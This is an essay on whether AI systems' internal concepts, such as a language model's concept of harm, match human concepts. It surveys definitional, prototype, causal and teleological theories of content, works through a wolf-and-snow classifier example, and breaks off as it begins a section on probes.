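# Whether AI systems' internal concepts match human concepts

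## Concepts, words and internal states

A concept is a reusable internal representation that a thinker uses to pick out a kind of thing, a property or an individual. People use their concept of a dog to recognise dogs, remember them and reason about them. AI systems that learn from data also form internal states that sort their inputs, and researchers often call these states concepts too, such as a network's concept of a dog or of a lie. Whether this description is literally true depends on what makes two concepts the same, which philosophers and psychologists debated long before neural networks existed.

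Suppose a developer instructs a language model, a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece, to avoid helping with harm. When one user asks how to get rid of old paint thinner, the reply explains where to take it and warns against pouring it down the kitchen drain. When another asks how to secretly put paint thinner into a neighbour's well, the reply is a refusal. After reading a few hundred sensible replies like these, the developer might well conclude that the model has the concept of harm.

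That would be true if some state inside the model tracked harm and shaped the replies. But the state might instead track hostile wording, or the sort of request that human raters marked down during training. Each of these is a proxy for harm, a property that usually goes with harm and that a system can track in its place. All of these states would lead to the same replies to the two paint-thinner requests.

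The English word "harm" and the German word "Schaden" express much the same concept. A conception is what a thinker believes about the things a concept picks out. A toxicologist and a libertarian lawyer may have very different conceptions of harm, yet they seem to be arguing about the same thing when they disagree over whether an insult does any. The content of a representation is what it is about, and so what would make it correct or mistaken. Reference is the relation between a word or concept and what it picks out in the world. The extension of a concept is everything it correctly applies to, including cases that nobody has yet classified or that everybody has classified wrongly.

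In *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, the philosophers Laurence and Margolis (1999) compare having the same concept to uttering the same sentence. Two people can utter the same sentence although each makes their own noises, because the noises are of the same type. Likewise, two people have the same concept when each has their own representation of the same type. For a person and a neural network, the difficulty is deciding what makes two representations the same type. Brain cells and arrays of numbers have little in common physically, so if their representations are of the same type, it must be because of what they are about or what they do.

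### How a language model comes by its internal states

A language model starts as a very large set of random numbers, called weights. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The network combines these lists layer by layer, using the weights, and the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input are called activations. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. Training penalizes the model based on *p*, the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next in the text. The penalty is usually −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 3 when *p* is 0.05. An algorithm calculates whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the penalty, changes all the weights slightly, and moves on to the next batch of text.

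A network at this stage continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They also use human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model's weights so that its answers score higher. Nobody enters a concept at any point. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, describe the structure of a deep network as a space of possible weight settings, each a different hypothesis about how to get from data to judgments, and learning as a search for settings that predict well. The developers choose the space, the data and the penalty. They can also write a page on what counts as harm, but the network processes that page as more text, and training still produces the state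 that governs its refusals.

### Concepts as definitions

If concepts were definitions, comparing a model's with a person's would be simple in principle. One would write out the definition of harm, for example, and check whether the model's internal state fit it. The classical theory holds that most concepts are definitions, each giving conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for something to fall under the concept. The standard example is "bachelor", which supposedly breaks down into "unmarried", "adult" and "male". The view has its roots in Socrates, who, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, asked what all pious things share and tested each answer against counterexamples.

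The theory lasted so long because it explained several things with the same set of components. On this account, a learner acquires a concept by putting its components together, recognises an instance by checking for each component, and uses the concept to refer to whatever satisfies them all. According to Laurence and Margolis, the theory faced no serious challenges until the 1950s in philosophy and the 1970s in psychology.

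The best-known challenge comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He asks what board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic games have in common, and tells the reader to look instead of assuming that there must be something. Patience involves no competition, because one person plays it alone, and a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Wittgenstein concludes that games are connected by overlapping similarities, like the members of a family, who share build, eye colour and gait in different combinations. One can draw a sharp boundary around "game" for a special purpose, but people used the word without difficulty before anyone drew one. He thought the problem was worse for ethical words, and "harm" is at least partly one. He compared looking for definitions in ethics to trying to draw a sharp outline around colours that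 run into each other.

Philosophers have since looked hard for definitions and found very few. "Knowledge" once seemed to mean justified true belief, but in 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples. Laurence and Margolis quote a later example of the same kind. Henry watches what he takes to be the Wimbledon final and sees McEnroe win. The cameras have failed and the broadcast is a recording of last year's match, but McEnroe is at that moment winning again. Henry's belief that McEnroe is this year's champion is true, and he has good reason for it, yet hardly anyone would say that he knows it. Philosophers proposed dozens of repairs, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) reports that no complete definition has won agreement. Everyday words are also hard to define. The philosopher Jerry Fodor tried to define the verb "paint" using the noun. Covering a surface with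 paint is not enough, since an exploding paint factory does not paint the bystanders. Adding an agent who does it intentionally is not enough either, since Michelangelo intentionally covered the Sistine ceiling with paint but was painting a picture, not the ceiling. Even defining "bachelor" as an unmarried man is questionable, because it is unclear whether the Pope is a bachelor.

Definitions might still exist but be hard to state, so psychologists looked for traces of them in behaviour. Walter Kintsch had people listen for a particular speech sound while following a sentence. People respond more slowly in this task when a demanding word comes just before the sound. If "convince" means "cause to believe", it should be more demanding than "believe", but Kintsch found no difference. Laurence and Margolis do not think this result is decisive, because the mind might store a definition as a single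 chunk, or might keep its parts available for inference without retrieving them each time.

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded from students' judgments that everyday categories have no clear line between members and nonmembers. When asked again, the students changed their minds about 22% of the intermediate cases, such as whether an olive is a fruit, but under 3% of the clear ones, according to a passage quoted in the online essay *Concepts Don't Work That Way*. A defender of definitions can explain some of this vagueness, because a good definition can contain vague words. "Black cat" has a good definition, for example, but is vague exactly where "black" is vague.

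### Ignorance and error

The arguments that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s are stronger, because they apply even when people have a definition in mind. Laurence and Margolis illustrate them with smallpox, which people once blamed on evil spirits, divine punishment or bad blood. We say that these people were wrong about smallpox. But if their beliefs had defined their concept, they would have been thinking of some other ailment, one that spirits really do cause, and would not have been wrong about smallpox. They also didn't know about the microscopic agent that causes the disease, so they had only symptoms to go on. Symptoms could not have defined the concept either, because a real case can lack them and a different disease can produce them.

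Kripke made a similar case about names. Suppose the only thing someone believes about Gödel is that he discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic, but a man called Schmidt made the discovery and Gödel stole it. On the definitional view, this person's "Gödel" would refer to Schmidt. Most philosophers find that absurd and say that the person has a false belief about Gödel. Another argument against the definitional view is that gold would still be gold if some new gas in the atmosphere changed its colour, so being a yellow metal cannot be what makes something gold.

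A developer who quizzes a model about harm is testing its conception of harm. A model that makes errors about which things hurt people could still have an internal state that refers to harm, just as our ancestors could refer to smallpox despite their mistaken beliefs about it. Even a flawless definition doesn't show that the state behind a model's refusals follows that definition.

The argument's scope is less certain. Edouard Machery and colleagues, whose research is cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, question whether people everywhere share the intuition about Gödel. Laurence and Margolis add that even committed followers of Kripke and Putnam disagree over whether the argument extends beyond names and natural kinds, which are groupings found in nature, such as gold or tigers. Harm is not a name and does not appear to be a natural kind. Still, if the description in a thinker's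 head does not fix what a term refers to, any account has to explain what does. Kripke and Putnam looked for the answer in the causal history that connects a term to the thing, an idea that proponents of informational theories of content later developed differently.

### Prototypes, and why typicality does not fix extension

Psychologists meanwhile proposed prototype theory as a replacement for definitions. It holds that a concept encodes the properties its members tend to have, and that something falls under the concept if it has enough of them. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, supplied much of the evidence. They had 400 students list attributes of the members of six categories, including furniture, fruit and weapons, with twenty members each. They scored each attribute by how many of the twenty members had it, then added up the scores of each member's attributes. Four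 of the categories had exactly one listed attribute common to all twenty members, and the other two had none. Some of these common attributes didn't distinguish the category anyway, since "you eat it" is true of many things besides fruit. The members with the highest totals were generally those that people had rated as the best examples.

The theory also explains why people are quicker to agree that an apple is a fruit than that a pomegranate is. A common model, from Amos Tversky, measures similarity by counting the features two things share and subtracting those that only one of them has. Laurence and Margolis apply it to "bird" using six features: it flies, sings, lays eggs, is small, nests in trees and eats insects. A robin has all six and scores 6, while a chicken only lays eggs and scores 1 − 5 = −4.

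Yet a chicken is a bird. A small insect-eating bat would score 3 − 3 = 0 on the same six features, well above the chicken, so no cut-off on this scale includes the chicken and excludes the bat. A prototype theorist could add feathers to the list and weight them heavily. That would help separate the chicken from the bat, but a plucked chicken is still a bird. The same problem arises with grandmothers. Grey hair and baking are typical of them, but Tina Turner, one of Laurence and Margolis's examples, was also a grandmother. Even children tend to say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog.

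Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman showed in 1983 that people rate some members of a category as more typical than others even when a definition clearly settles membership. Their subjects rated 8 a better example of an even number than 34 and were faster to confirm that 8 is even, though they all agreed that a number is either even or not. The ratings seem to reflect how easily people recognize a member rather than what makes it a member.

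Laurence and Margolis argue that a thinker's sorting procedure does not fix the extension of her concept. In their example, Jane, who is afraid of snakes, mistakes a vine on the path for one. If her sorting fixed the extension of her concept of a snake, the vine would fall under it and she would have made no mistake. The same goes for a network. If "harm, for this model" meant whatever triggers its refusals, the model could never refuse wrongly, and the developer's worry about proxies would make no sense.

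A theory of concepts still has to account for typicality effects, such as people rating robins as more typical birds than chickens. Laurence and Margolis propose that a concept has a core without internal structure, which refers through its causal links to the world. On their account, prototypes and more theory-like beliefs attach to this core, and people use them to sort things and reason about them. If they are right, a network that has learned from human writing might well reproduce human typicality ratings, but this would not settle what its internal state refers to.

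### What sameness could mean

Researchers can compare a language model's concepts with human concepts without first deciding whether the model is conscious or understands anything in the full sense that a person does. They can study what an internal state responds to and what it does inside the system. Showing that a model is conscious would not show that its concepts match human ones, since two conscious people can have different concepts. Some philosophers object that only a conscious mind can have states that are about anything. In their view, talk of a network's concepts is at best shorthand for how it sorts things, though they can still ask whether it sorts things as people do.

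Two concepts can be the same by three main standards. They have the same reference when they pick out the same thing, kind or property in the world. They have the same role when they take part in the same inferences and associations. They have the same similarity structure when the distances among many items form the same pattern in both systems, for example with robins near sparrows and far from ostriches. A pair of concepts can meet one standard but not another. A modern virologist and someone who blamed smallpox on spirits refer to the same disease, but the virologist infers that a vaccine will help, while the other person infers that prayer will.

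## How causal and informational links fix what a concept is about

A tree usually adds one ring to its trunk each year, so a stump with twelve rings comes from a tree that lived for twelve years. The seasons produce the rings, and this is enough for their number to indicate the tree's age, without anyone agreeing that rings should stand for years. Causal theories of mental content try to explain what thoughts are about in the same way. On the simplest version, a thought is about dogs because dogs cause thoughts of that type.

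If causal links fix what a concept is about, people who blamed smallpox on spirits were still thinking about smallpox, because the disease caused their thoughts. The approach could also cover machines, since a dog, for example, can affect the internal states of something without a brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe did much to start the current debate. Stampe asked what makes a photograph a picture of Judy and not of her identical twin, Trudy. It is a picture of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Resemblance can't be the reason, since the photograph looks just as much like Trudy.

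But thoughts have many causes. A blow to the head might make someone think of a dog, and the thought would still be about a dog, not the blow. Most of the work on these theories tries to separate the causes that fix what a thought is about from the rest.

### Dretske's condition

Fred Dretske based his theory on information instead of bare causation. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines it as follows. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when

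P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

Here *s* is the thing at the source, *F* is a property it may have, and *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if this is certain given the reading but not without it. The *k* matters because the same signal can give one receiver more information than another. Suppose a chess player learns that her opponent's knight has not moved to a particular square. If she knows that other pieces block every remaining square but one, she also learns where the knight is, while someone who cannot see the board learns only that it is not on that particular square.

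For Dretske, a signal carries the information that something is the case only if it makes the probability of that exactly 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that an animal is a wolf and 0.91 probable that it is male, while the probability that it is a male wolf was below 0.9. The signal would then carry each piece of information but not the two together. Information could also be lost in transmission. If C makes B 0.91 probable, and B makes A 0.91 probable, the probability of A given C can fall to about 0.83, even though each link met the threshold. Dretske adds that a person who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, and he sees no reason to say that she has the information that it is.

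Dretske's requirement of probability 1 faces the objection that nothing in the real world is ever certain. He replies that all talk of information takes some background conditions as fixed. A voltmeter's spring could go soft, for example, but engineers ignore that possibility when they work out what the needle shows. He admits that choosing which conditions to hold fixed is partly pragmatic. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, calls the requirement a mistake, but not one fatal to the general plan. Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* and in his replies to its reviewers, uses a much weaker condition, on which a state carries information about a property if the state's occurrence changes the probability that the property is present. The phrase "carries information about" usually has this weaker sense.

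Dretske also requires the dependence to be lawful. If two rooms happen to be equally warm, a thermometer in one shows the correct temperature for both, but it carries information only about its own room, because only a change there would change the reading.

Under Dretske's definition, something can carry the information that an animal is a dog only if the animal is a dog. He holds that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But thoughts are often false, so the content of a thought cannot simply be the information it carries.

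### Fodor's atomism

Jerry Fodor adopted the idea of a lawful link and argued that such links alone fix the content of simple concepts. Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, explains that for Fodor, a person has the concept ELM (philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals) if her brain is locked onto the property of being an elm, meaning that there is a law by which elms cause ELM to occur in her head. Her concepts TREE, LEAF and BEECH contribute nothing to the content of ELM, even if she never thinks of elms without thinking of trees. Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, defines informational atomism as the view that a concept's content consists entirely of links between mind and world, and that the concepts behind single words have no internal structure.

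Fodor had several motives. One was that people with different beliefs must be able to share a concept. Another was his view that sorting skills cannot determine which concept a person has. A closed straight-edged figure has three angles exactly when it has three sides, so a person who sorts shapes by their angles and a person who sorts them by their sides end up with the same piles, even though they are thinking about different features. Fodor concluded that the difference between the two ways of sorting depends on which concept each person uses, so it cannot explain what makes the concepts different.

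Many people who talk about elms cannot tell an elm from a beech. This seems to be a problem for a theory that requires their brains to respond to elms. Fodor answers that they can tell the difference by asking a botanist. The botanist is like an astronomer's telescope, which helps the astronomer's thoughts of stars vary with the stars but is not part of what "star" means.

To compare a network's concept of a dog with a person's, an atomist would therefore ask which property each concept is locked onto. How much the network knows about dogs would matter only to the extent that it helped maintain that link.

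### Cows on dark nights

Suppose someone sees a cow in a field on a dark night and thinks HORSE. The thought is mistaken, but cows seen under these conditions reliably cause it. If HORSE refers to whatever reliably causes it, then it refers to both horses and cows on dark nights, and the person has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the theory wrongly gives the concept the content "horse or cow on a dark night". *A Problem for Information Theoretic Semantics* (Zalabardo, 1995) makes the same point with a cow that looks like a horse. If it is a law that horses trigger HORSE, it is also a law that horsy-looking cows do.

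One response is to count only what causes HORSE in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. Fodor objected that this needs a further argument, because one could say that HORSE means horse in daylight but "horse or cow" at night. Dretske had proposed counting only what happens while a person is learning the concept. On this view, a teacher corrects a child until the child's internal state responds to horses, and anything else that triggers the state after that is a mistake. Fodor replied that learning has no clear end point. More seriously, a cow on a dark night would also have triggered the state during the lessons, if one had turned up. If the child learned HORSE rather than HORSE-OR-DARK-COW, this seems to be because of what the teacher had in mind. But the teacher's intentions already have content, which is what the theory is supposed to explain.

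Fodor's own solution is called asymmetric dependence. Cows trigger HORSE only because horses do. If horses stopped triggering HORSE, cows on dark nights would stop too, since a person who makes the error is taking the cow for a horse. But if cows stopped triggering it, say because the person's night vision improved, horses would carry on as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory in three conditions. A symbol "X" means X if:

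1. it is a law that Xs cause "X"s;
2. for anything else that causes "X"s, its doing so depends on Xs causing "X"s, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds at a single time, and is not a matter of what came first.

Fodor needs the last condition because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, yet salivation does not mean food. He can reply that after training, the bell would still make the dog salivate for a while even if food suddenly stopped doing so.

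The theory gives the right result in many cases. The question "What kind of animal wins the Derby?" activates HORSE, but presumably only because HORSE already responds to horses. But Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa pointed out that a well-placed electrode could trigger the neurons for HORSE whether or not horses did. The electrode's effect does not depend on horses, so the second condition fails, as it would for nearly every concept in nearly every brain. Researchers can do the same to a network by overwriting its activations. A defender could exclude causes that bypass the senses, but would then have to explain, without mentioning content, why only causes that act through the senses should count.

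Jade poses a different problem for the theory. People called two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, "jade" before chemists could tell them apart. Anything that stopped jadeite from triggering the concept JADE would also have stopped nephrite, and vice versa. The laws linking the two minerals to the concept depend on each other, so neither is more basic, and the theory cannot establish that JADE means jadeite or that it means nephrite. It also cannot establish that JADE means jade, because breaking the link with either mineral would also break the link with jade.

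The hardest objection to Fodor's theory seems to be that it is circular. The theory says that cows can trigger HORSE only because horses can. The obvious explanation is that HORSE means horse and people sometimes mistake cows for horses, but this uses the meaning to explain the dependence, and the theory was meant to do the opposite. Jacob suspects that Fodor has already assumed the difference between correct and mistaken uses. Fodor could reply that he is only stating a sufficient condition for meaning, and that finding the mechanism is up to psychologists. But until somebody describes one, it is hard to know whether any real brain state meets the condition.

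### Which link in the chain

When a person sees a dog, light from the dog forms a pattern on her retina, the retina sends signals along the optic nerve, and eventually some neurons fire, which amounts to her thinking DOG. Both the dog and the pattern cause this thought, the pattern more directly. A causal theory of what concepts are about therefore has to explain why the thought is about the dog, a distant cause, rather than the pattern or another nearer cause. Philosophers call this the distality problem.

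Asymmetric dependence seems to give the wrong answer about what the concept DOG means. If all dogs produced a single retinal pattern, the link between dogs and DOG would depend on the link between the pattern and DOG, and not the reverse. Dogs that changed their appearance would no longer trigger DOG, but the old pattern still would. If the pattern stopped triggering DOG, dogs would stop as well. By Fodor's conditions, DOG would therefore mean the retinal pattern. In reality, dogs produce countless patterns, as well as barks and smells, so no single one is essential. But the link with dogs still doesn't count as basic, because it would collapse if all the sensory links did.

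The variety of sensory inputs that lead to a thought helps somewhat to fix what the thought is about. Dretske notes that an unlimited number of inputs can lead to the same thought without having any physical feature in common. The side view of a dachshund and a bark heard through a wall are linked because dogs produce both. So "dog" is at least the simplest description of what the concept DOG responds to. A critic can still insist that DOG means "this pattern or that pattern or that sound", however long the list.

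A similar problem arises at the inner end of the causal chain. Zalabardo imagines someone whose judgments are English words written on slips of paper inside her head. Horses cause slips that read "horse" and hornets cause slips that read "hornet", so both cause slips that begin with "hor". If every property of a slip could carry content, each of these slips would mean "horse or hornet". A theory must therefore specify which features of an internal state matter, as well as which features of the world. In a neural network, the candidates include the activation of a single unit and a pattern of activation across thousands of units.

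### Wolves in the snow

A unit's correlation with a category does little to settle what the unit represents. Suppose there are 500 photographs of wolves and 500 of huskies, with snow visible in 90% of the wolf photographs and 10% of the husky photographs. One unit in an image classifier fires whenever there is snow. Another responds to the wolves themselves but gets one photograph in ten wrong, whatever the background. Both units distinguish wolves from huskies with 90% accuracy.

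| Photographs | Number | Snow unit fires | Wolf unit fires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wolves in snow | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| Wolves without snow | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Huskies in snow | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Huskies without snow | 450 | 0 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

Each unit fires for 500 photographs, of which 450 show wolves. The information a unit carries about "wolf" is how much its firing or silence reduces the uncertainty about whether the photograph shows a wolf. Beforehand the odds are even, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards the odds are nine to one, and the uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. Both units therefore carry about 0.53 bits about "wolf". By Dretske's strict condition, neither carries the information that the animal is a wolf, because the probability is only 0.9.

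In 900 of the photographs, snow is present exactly when a wolf is, so a unit's behavior on them can't show which of the two it tracks. The snow unit even looks like the better wolf detector there, since it is right on all 900 and the wolf unit is right on only 810. On the other 100, the wolf unit is right about wolves 90 times and the snow unit is always wrong.

Measuring the units' information about snow also separates them only because of the 100 mixed photographs. Over the whole set, the snow unit carries 1 bit about snow, while the wolf unit carries about 0.32 bits. Without the mixed photographs, each unit would carry exactly as much information about snow as about wolves, namely 1 bit for the snow unit and 0.53 bits for the wolf unit.

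Dretske describes the same test for a child learning the concept WATER. Everything the teacher calls water also contains oxygen, so the child might have learned OXYGEN instead. Dretske suggests showing her rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. If she does not call them water, she was not responding to oxygen. In his view, a learner's concept depends on the features that cause the response, not on features that were merely present in the training examples.

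The mixed photographs show what the snow unit responds to, but not whether it ever makes a mistake. It could be a perfect snow detector or a poor wolf detector that misclassifies every husky in the snow. Both descriptions fit all 1,000 results equally well.

### Adding a selection history

The level of mercury in a glass tube depends on temperature and, in some designs, also on air pressure, so the same tube could serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge. Whether a reading is wrong depends on which the tube is for. Teleological theories of content, or teleosemantics, apply this idea to the mind. On these theories, internal states have functions, much as hearts do, and a state misrepresents when it occurs without the condition it is supposed to indicate. This gives thoughts a standard they can fail to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*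 explains that accounting for such a standard is a problem for every attempt to explain content in terms of natural facts.

Nobody designed the brain, so Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander look to evolution for the source of its functions. Suppose a mutation gives some rabbits neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. Dogs catch fewer of these rabbits, so the rabbits leave more offspring and the neurons spread. The neurons now have the function of registering dogs, because doing so kept them in the population. When one of them fires at a fox-coloured bush, it has misfired, however often this happens. The theory also has an answer to the distality problem, since dogs, not patterns on their retinas, harmed the rabbits' ancestors.

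Fodor doubted that selection is precise enough to fix what a concept is about. Rabbits that freeze at anything that looks like a dog survive just as well as rabbits that freeze at dogs, so the neurons might equally represent dog look-alikes. Millikan and Neander replied that dogs eat rabbits and mere look-alikes don't, so only dogs explain why the neurons spread. The philosopher Nicholas Agar thought this reasoning favored "predator of a certain kind" over their answer, "dog", because it would explain the rabbits' survival better. Fodor also found it implausible that natural selection had shaped individual mental representations, particularly of things like skyscrapers and film stars.

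Shea avoids that last difficulty by allowing learning, as well as evolution, to fix content. On his account, a state's content depends on the conditions that caused the system's behaviour to become stable. In his example, a rat sets off from a place in a maze while a cell in its brain is firing, and it finds food, which reinforces the whole disposition. The firing correlates with the rat's location, but also with a small black dot on the floor there and with the angles between things the rat can see. Only the location helped cause the success, because setting off in that direction leads to food from that location, not from every place with a dot on the floor. So the cell represents the location. Shea reasons the same way about a frog that flicks its tongue at flies. Being black correlates with being a fly, but flies help frogs survive because they are nutritious, not because they are black.

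This account gives an answer about the photographs that correlations alone could not. Suppose the snow unit alone switches on the classifier's answer "wolf", and its makers kept it because it usually found wolves. Then the unit seems to represent wolves, and it misrepresents huskies in the snow as wolves. If they had kept an identical unit because it found winter scenes, it would represent snow and would be correct every time. The classifier might instead combine the snow unit with others that respond to ears and muzzles. Shea describes a visual system that works out which way an object is moving from separate signals for colour and local motion, and he gives each signal a content that fits its part in the calculation. By the same reasoning, the snow unit would represent snow in the combined classifier, even though its makers only cared about wolves. It remains an open question whether training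 a language model can supply functions in this way.

The philosopher Frances Egan objects that too many correlations remain, and that Shea's choice among them reflects the interests of whoever is doing the explaining. Shea answers that it is a causal fact that location, not the dot, led the rat to food. He concedes some indeterminacy, since it may be unclear, for example, whether the frog's success is due to flies as a biological category or to nutritious flying objects. In the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan says that no existing informational or teleological theory picks out contents as fine-grained as the ones we ascribe to people. Shea's concession suggests that she is right about some cases, but his theory can still rule out black dots and retinal patterns, which is the kind of distinction that matters for the wolf and snow units.

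### Swampman

If content depends on history, something without a history has no thoughts. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, the molecules form an exact physical duplicate of a living man. This duplicate, Swampman, greets the man's friends and talks about the weather. Yet he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so his internal states have not acquired any functions. According to *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, people who find it obvious that he is thinking believe the case refutes the views of Millikan, Neander, Dretske and David Papineau.

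Some defenders of historical theories accept that Swampman has no thoughts at first. They see their theories as claims about the nature of content in the actual world, like the claim that water is H₂O. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemistry would not show that water isn't H₂O. Shea similarly thinks that intuitions about what a frog's brain represents have almost no value as evidence.

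This reply makes it unclear what beliefs explain. Swampman behaves just as the original man would have, so friends could predict his actions equally well by ascribing beliefs to him, even if he has none. Shea would say that beliefs explain success. Correlations between Swampman's brain and the world can explain why he reliably reaches the fridge, but not why reaching it counts as getting something right.

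On theories that let learning create functions, Swampman might lack content only briefly, because he would start to acquire functions as soon as results reinforced any of his habits. Fodor's theory avoids the problem because asymmetric dependence concerns the laws that are true of a thinker now, and these are the same for Swampman as for the man he duplicates. Someone who is sure that Swampman is thinking therefore has a reason to prefer Fodor's theory, though it faces the objections about electrodes and circularity.

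Terence Horgan and John Tienson argue that some content depends only on conscious experience, so two beings with the same experiences share that content even if their surroundings differ. If they are right, Swampman would have such content from the start, provided he is conscious. Dretske and others reject the argument because they think that what an experience is like depends on what it represents.

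### Democracy

Causal theories suit concepts like dog and horse because these animals reflect light and make noises. People don't encounter a democracy in quite this way. They see ballot papers and parliament buildings, and mostly they read and hear the word "democracy".

An atomist could treat DEMOCRACY like ELM. Newspapers and political scientists would be the instruments that keep a person's thoughts in line with the facts, as botanists do for elms. But this requires a law that connects the property of being a democracy with what happens in people's heads. One of Jacob's main objections to informational atomism is that it has to count far too many properties as the kind that figure in laws, and being a democracy looks like a good example. These instruments are also less independent than telescopes, because a researcher who classifies countries has to decide whether elections are enough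 or whether a democracy also needs a free press. Two researchers who decide differently will disagree about a country with elections but no free press, and nothing in the causal chain shows which of them is wrong.

Another difficulty is that words can trigger a concept more reliably than the things they name. In Robert Rupert's 1999 theory, a mental symbol refers to the natural kind that is most efficient at causing it. If a person's symbol occurs all three times she meets one kind of animal, and four of the six times she meets another, it refers to the first kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a parent's question about which animal goes "oink" may bring PIG to a child's mind more reliably than real pigs do, so PIG would refer to the question. Words usually trigger DEMOCRACY in the same way. For a pupil who has only read about democracies, the countries seem to trigger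 the concept because people call them democracies, and not the other way round. By Fodor's test, her concept might then mean "thing that people call a democracy", and she could never be right in thinking that a country called a democracy was not one.

Addition and negation cannot cause anything, so causal theorists usually claim only a sufficient condition for content and leave mathematical and logical concepts to some other account. They can say that UNICORN combines HORSE and HORN, which each have their own causal link. DEMOCRACY might similarly combine concepts of voting, ruling and being free to object, but that would be a definition or close to one, which brings back all the difficulties of finding definitions. Horsey argues that the meaning of logical concepts depends partly on rules of inference, and that there is no principled line between these concepts and the rest. If he is right,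 the content of DEMOCRACY may also depend partly on its relations to other concepts, which atomists deny. The developer's concept of harm seems closer to DEMOCRACY than to HORSE in this respect.

### Two concepts of one thing

Water is H₂O, so whatever causes WATER to occur in someone's head is H₂O. But a person can have the concept WATER without ever having heard of hydrogen. If a concept were only a link to a property, WATER and H₂O would be the same concept.

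Dretske's theory can separate some pairs of this kind. If all the spheres in a room happen to be plastic, a state can carry the information that something is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic, because the connection between the two is accidental. But the connection between being water and being H₂O is not accidental, so any signal that carries the information that something is water also carries the information that it is H₂O. Dretske acknowledges that the distinctions between beliefs are finer than those between pieces of information.

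Fodor held that the concepts WATER and H₂O have the same content but are different mental symbols. H₂O is a complex symbol with HYDROGEN as a part, and WATER is not, so a person who lacks the concept HYDROGEN can have WATER but not H₂O. On this view, a network and a chemist could both have states that refer to water without having the same concept of it.

Jacob thinks Fodor's view gives up too much, because it leaves content out of the explanation of some behavior. He imagines that Oedipus believes a mug contains water and drinks from it, but does not believe that it contains H₂O, because he has no such concept. On this view, the two beliefs would have exactly the same content, so the shape of the symbol in Oedipus's head has to explain why he drinks. Fodor once suggested that such cases are rare breakdowns, and that people generally act as if they knew when two of their concepts pick out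 the same thing. Jacob replies that someone who doesn't know that water is H₂O lacks a piece of chemical knowledge and is not being irrational.

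## What counts as having the same concept, and how to test for it

WATER and H₂O refer to the same substance, but someone who knows no chemistry can reason with only the first. So two concepts can match in what they refer to but differ in their role in reasoning. A developer who asks whether a network has the human concept of harm needs to decide which kind of match she means, because each requires different evidence.

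### Sharing a reference

In *Concepts: Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong* (1998), Fodor lists five conditions that any theory of concepts must meet. One is that concepts are public, meaning that many people can and do share them. His main argument is that psychology needs general claims such as "thirsty people look for water". If everybody had a different concept of water, this claim would be true of one person at most, and she could not tell anyone else about it, because her word "water" would express a different concept from theirs. Fodor thinks people can share a concept despite very large differences in knowledge and experience. Einstein knew far more geometry than Fodor did, but both had the concept TRIANGLE. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, shared the concept TREE with people who could see and hear.

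All of these people would have the same concept if that only required having the same reference. Cases like Hesperus and Phosphorus are a problem for this criterion. These are the old names for the evening star and the morning star, and both refer to Venus, but someone can believe that Hesperus is a planet and doubt that Phosphorus is, without being irrational. Fodor treats this case like water and H₂O, as two mental symbols with one reference.

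Aydede (1998), in *Fodor on Concepts and Frege Puzzles*, argues that this answer conflicts with Fodor's own condition. If a concept is a reference plus a symbol, two people share HESPERUS only if their symbols are of the same type. Having the same reference doesn't make them the same type, because PHOSPHORUS has that reference too. Physical form can't be the test either, since hardly anyone expects a concept to look the same in every brain. The remaining option is what each symbol does in its owner's head, such as which other symbols it triggers, but Fodor had argued for years that this differs from person to person.

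Fodor could reply that people share only the reference of their concepts. Aydede objects that we readily explain the behaviour of whole crowds by the difference between two concepts of one thing. People in danger run towards Superman but would not run towards Clark Kent, though he is the same man. The people in the crowd therefore seem to share something beyond the reference of their concepts.

Lalumera (2005), in *Are Concepts Public?*, suggests that Fodor asks for too much in requiring people to share concepts before they can communicate. In her view, two people can talk about the Eiffel Tower as long as each has some way of keeping track of it, however different their ways are. Talking then makes their information about the tower more alike, and she thinks this explains much of the similarity between their concepts. Her weaker requirement suits a comparison between a person and a network,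 whose ways of keeping track of anything are bound to differ. It also means that the developer has to find out what the network's state tracks.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as harm, from a network's activations.

1. She collects, say, 3,000 requests, and people label each one as harmful or harmless.
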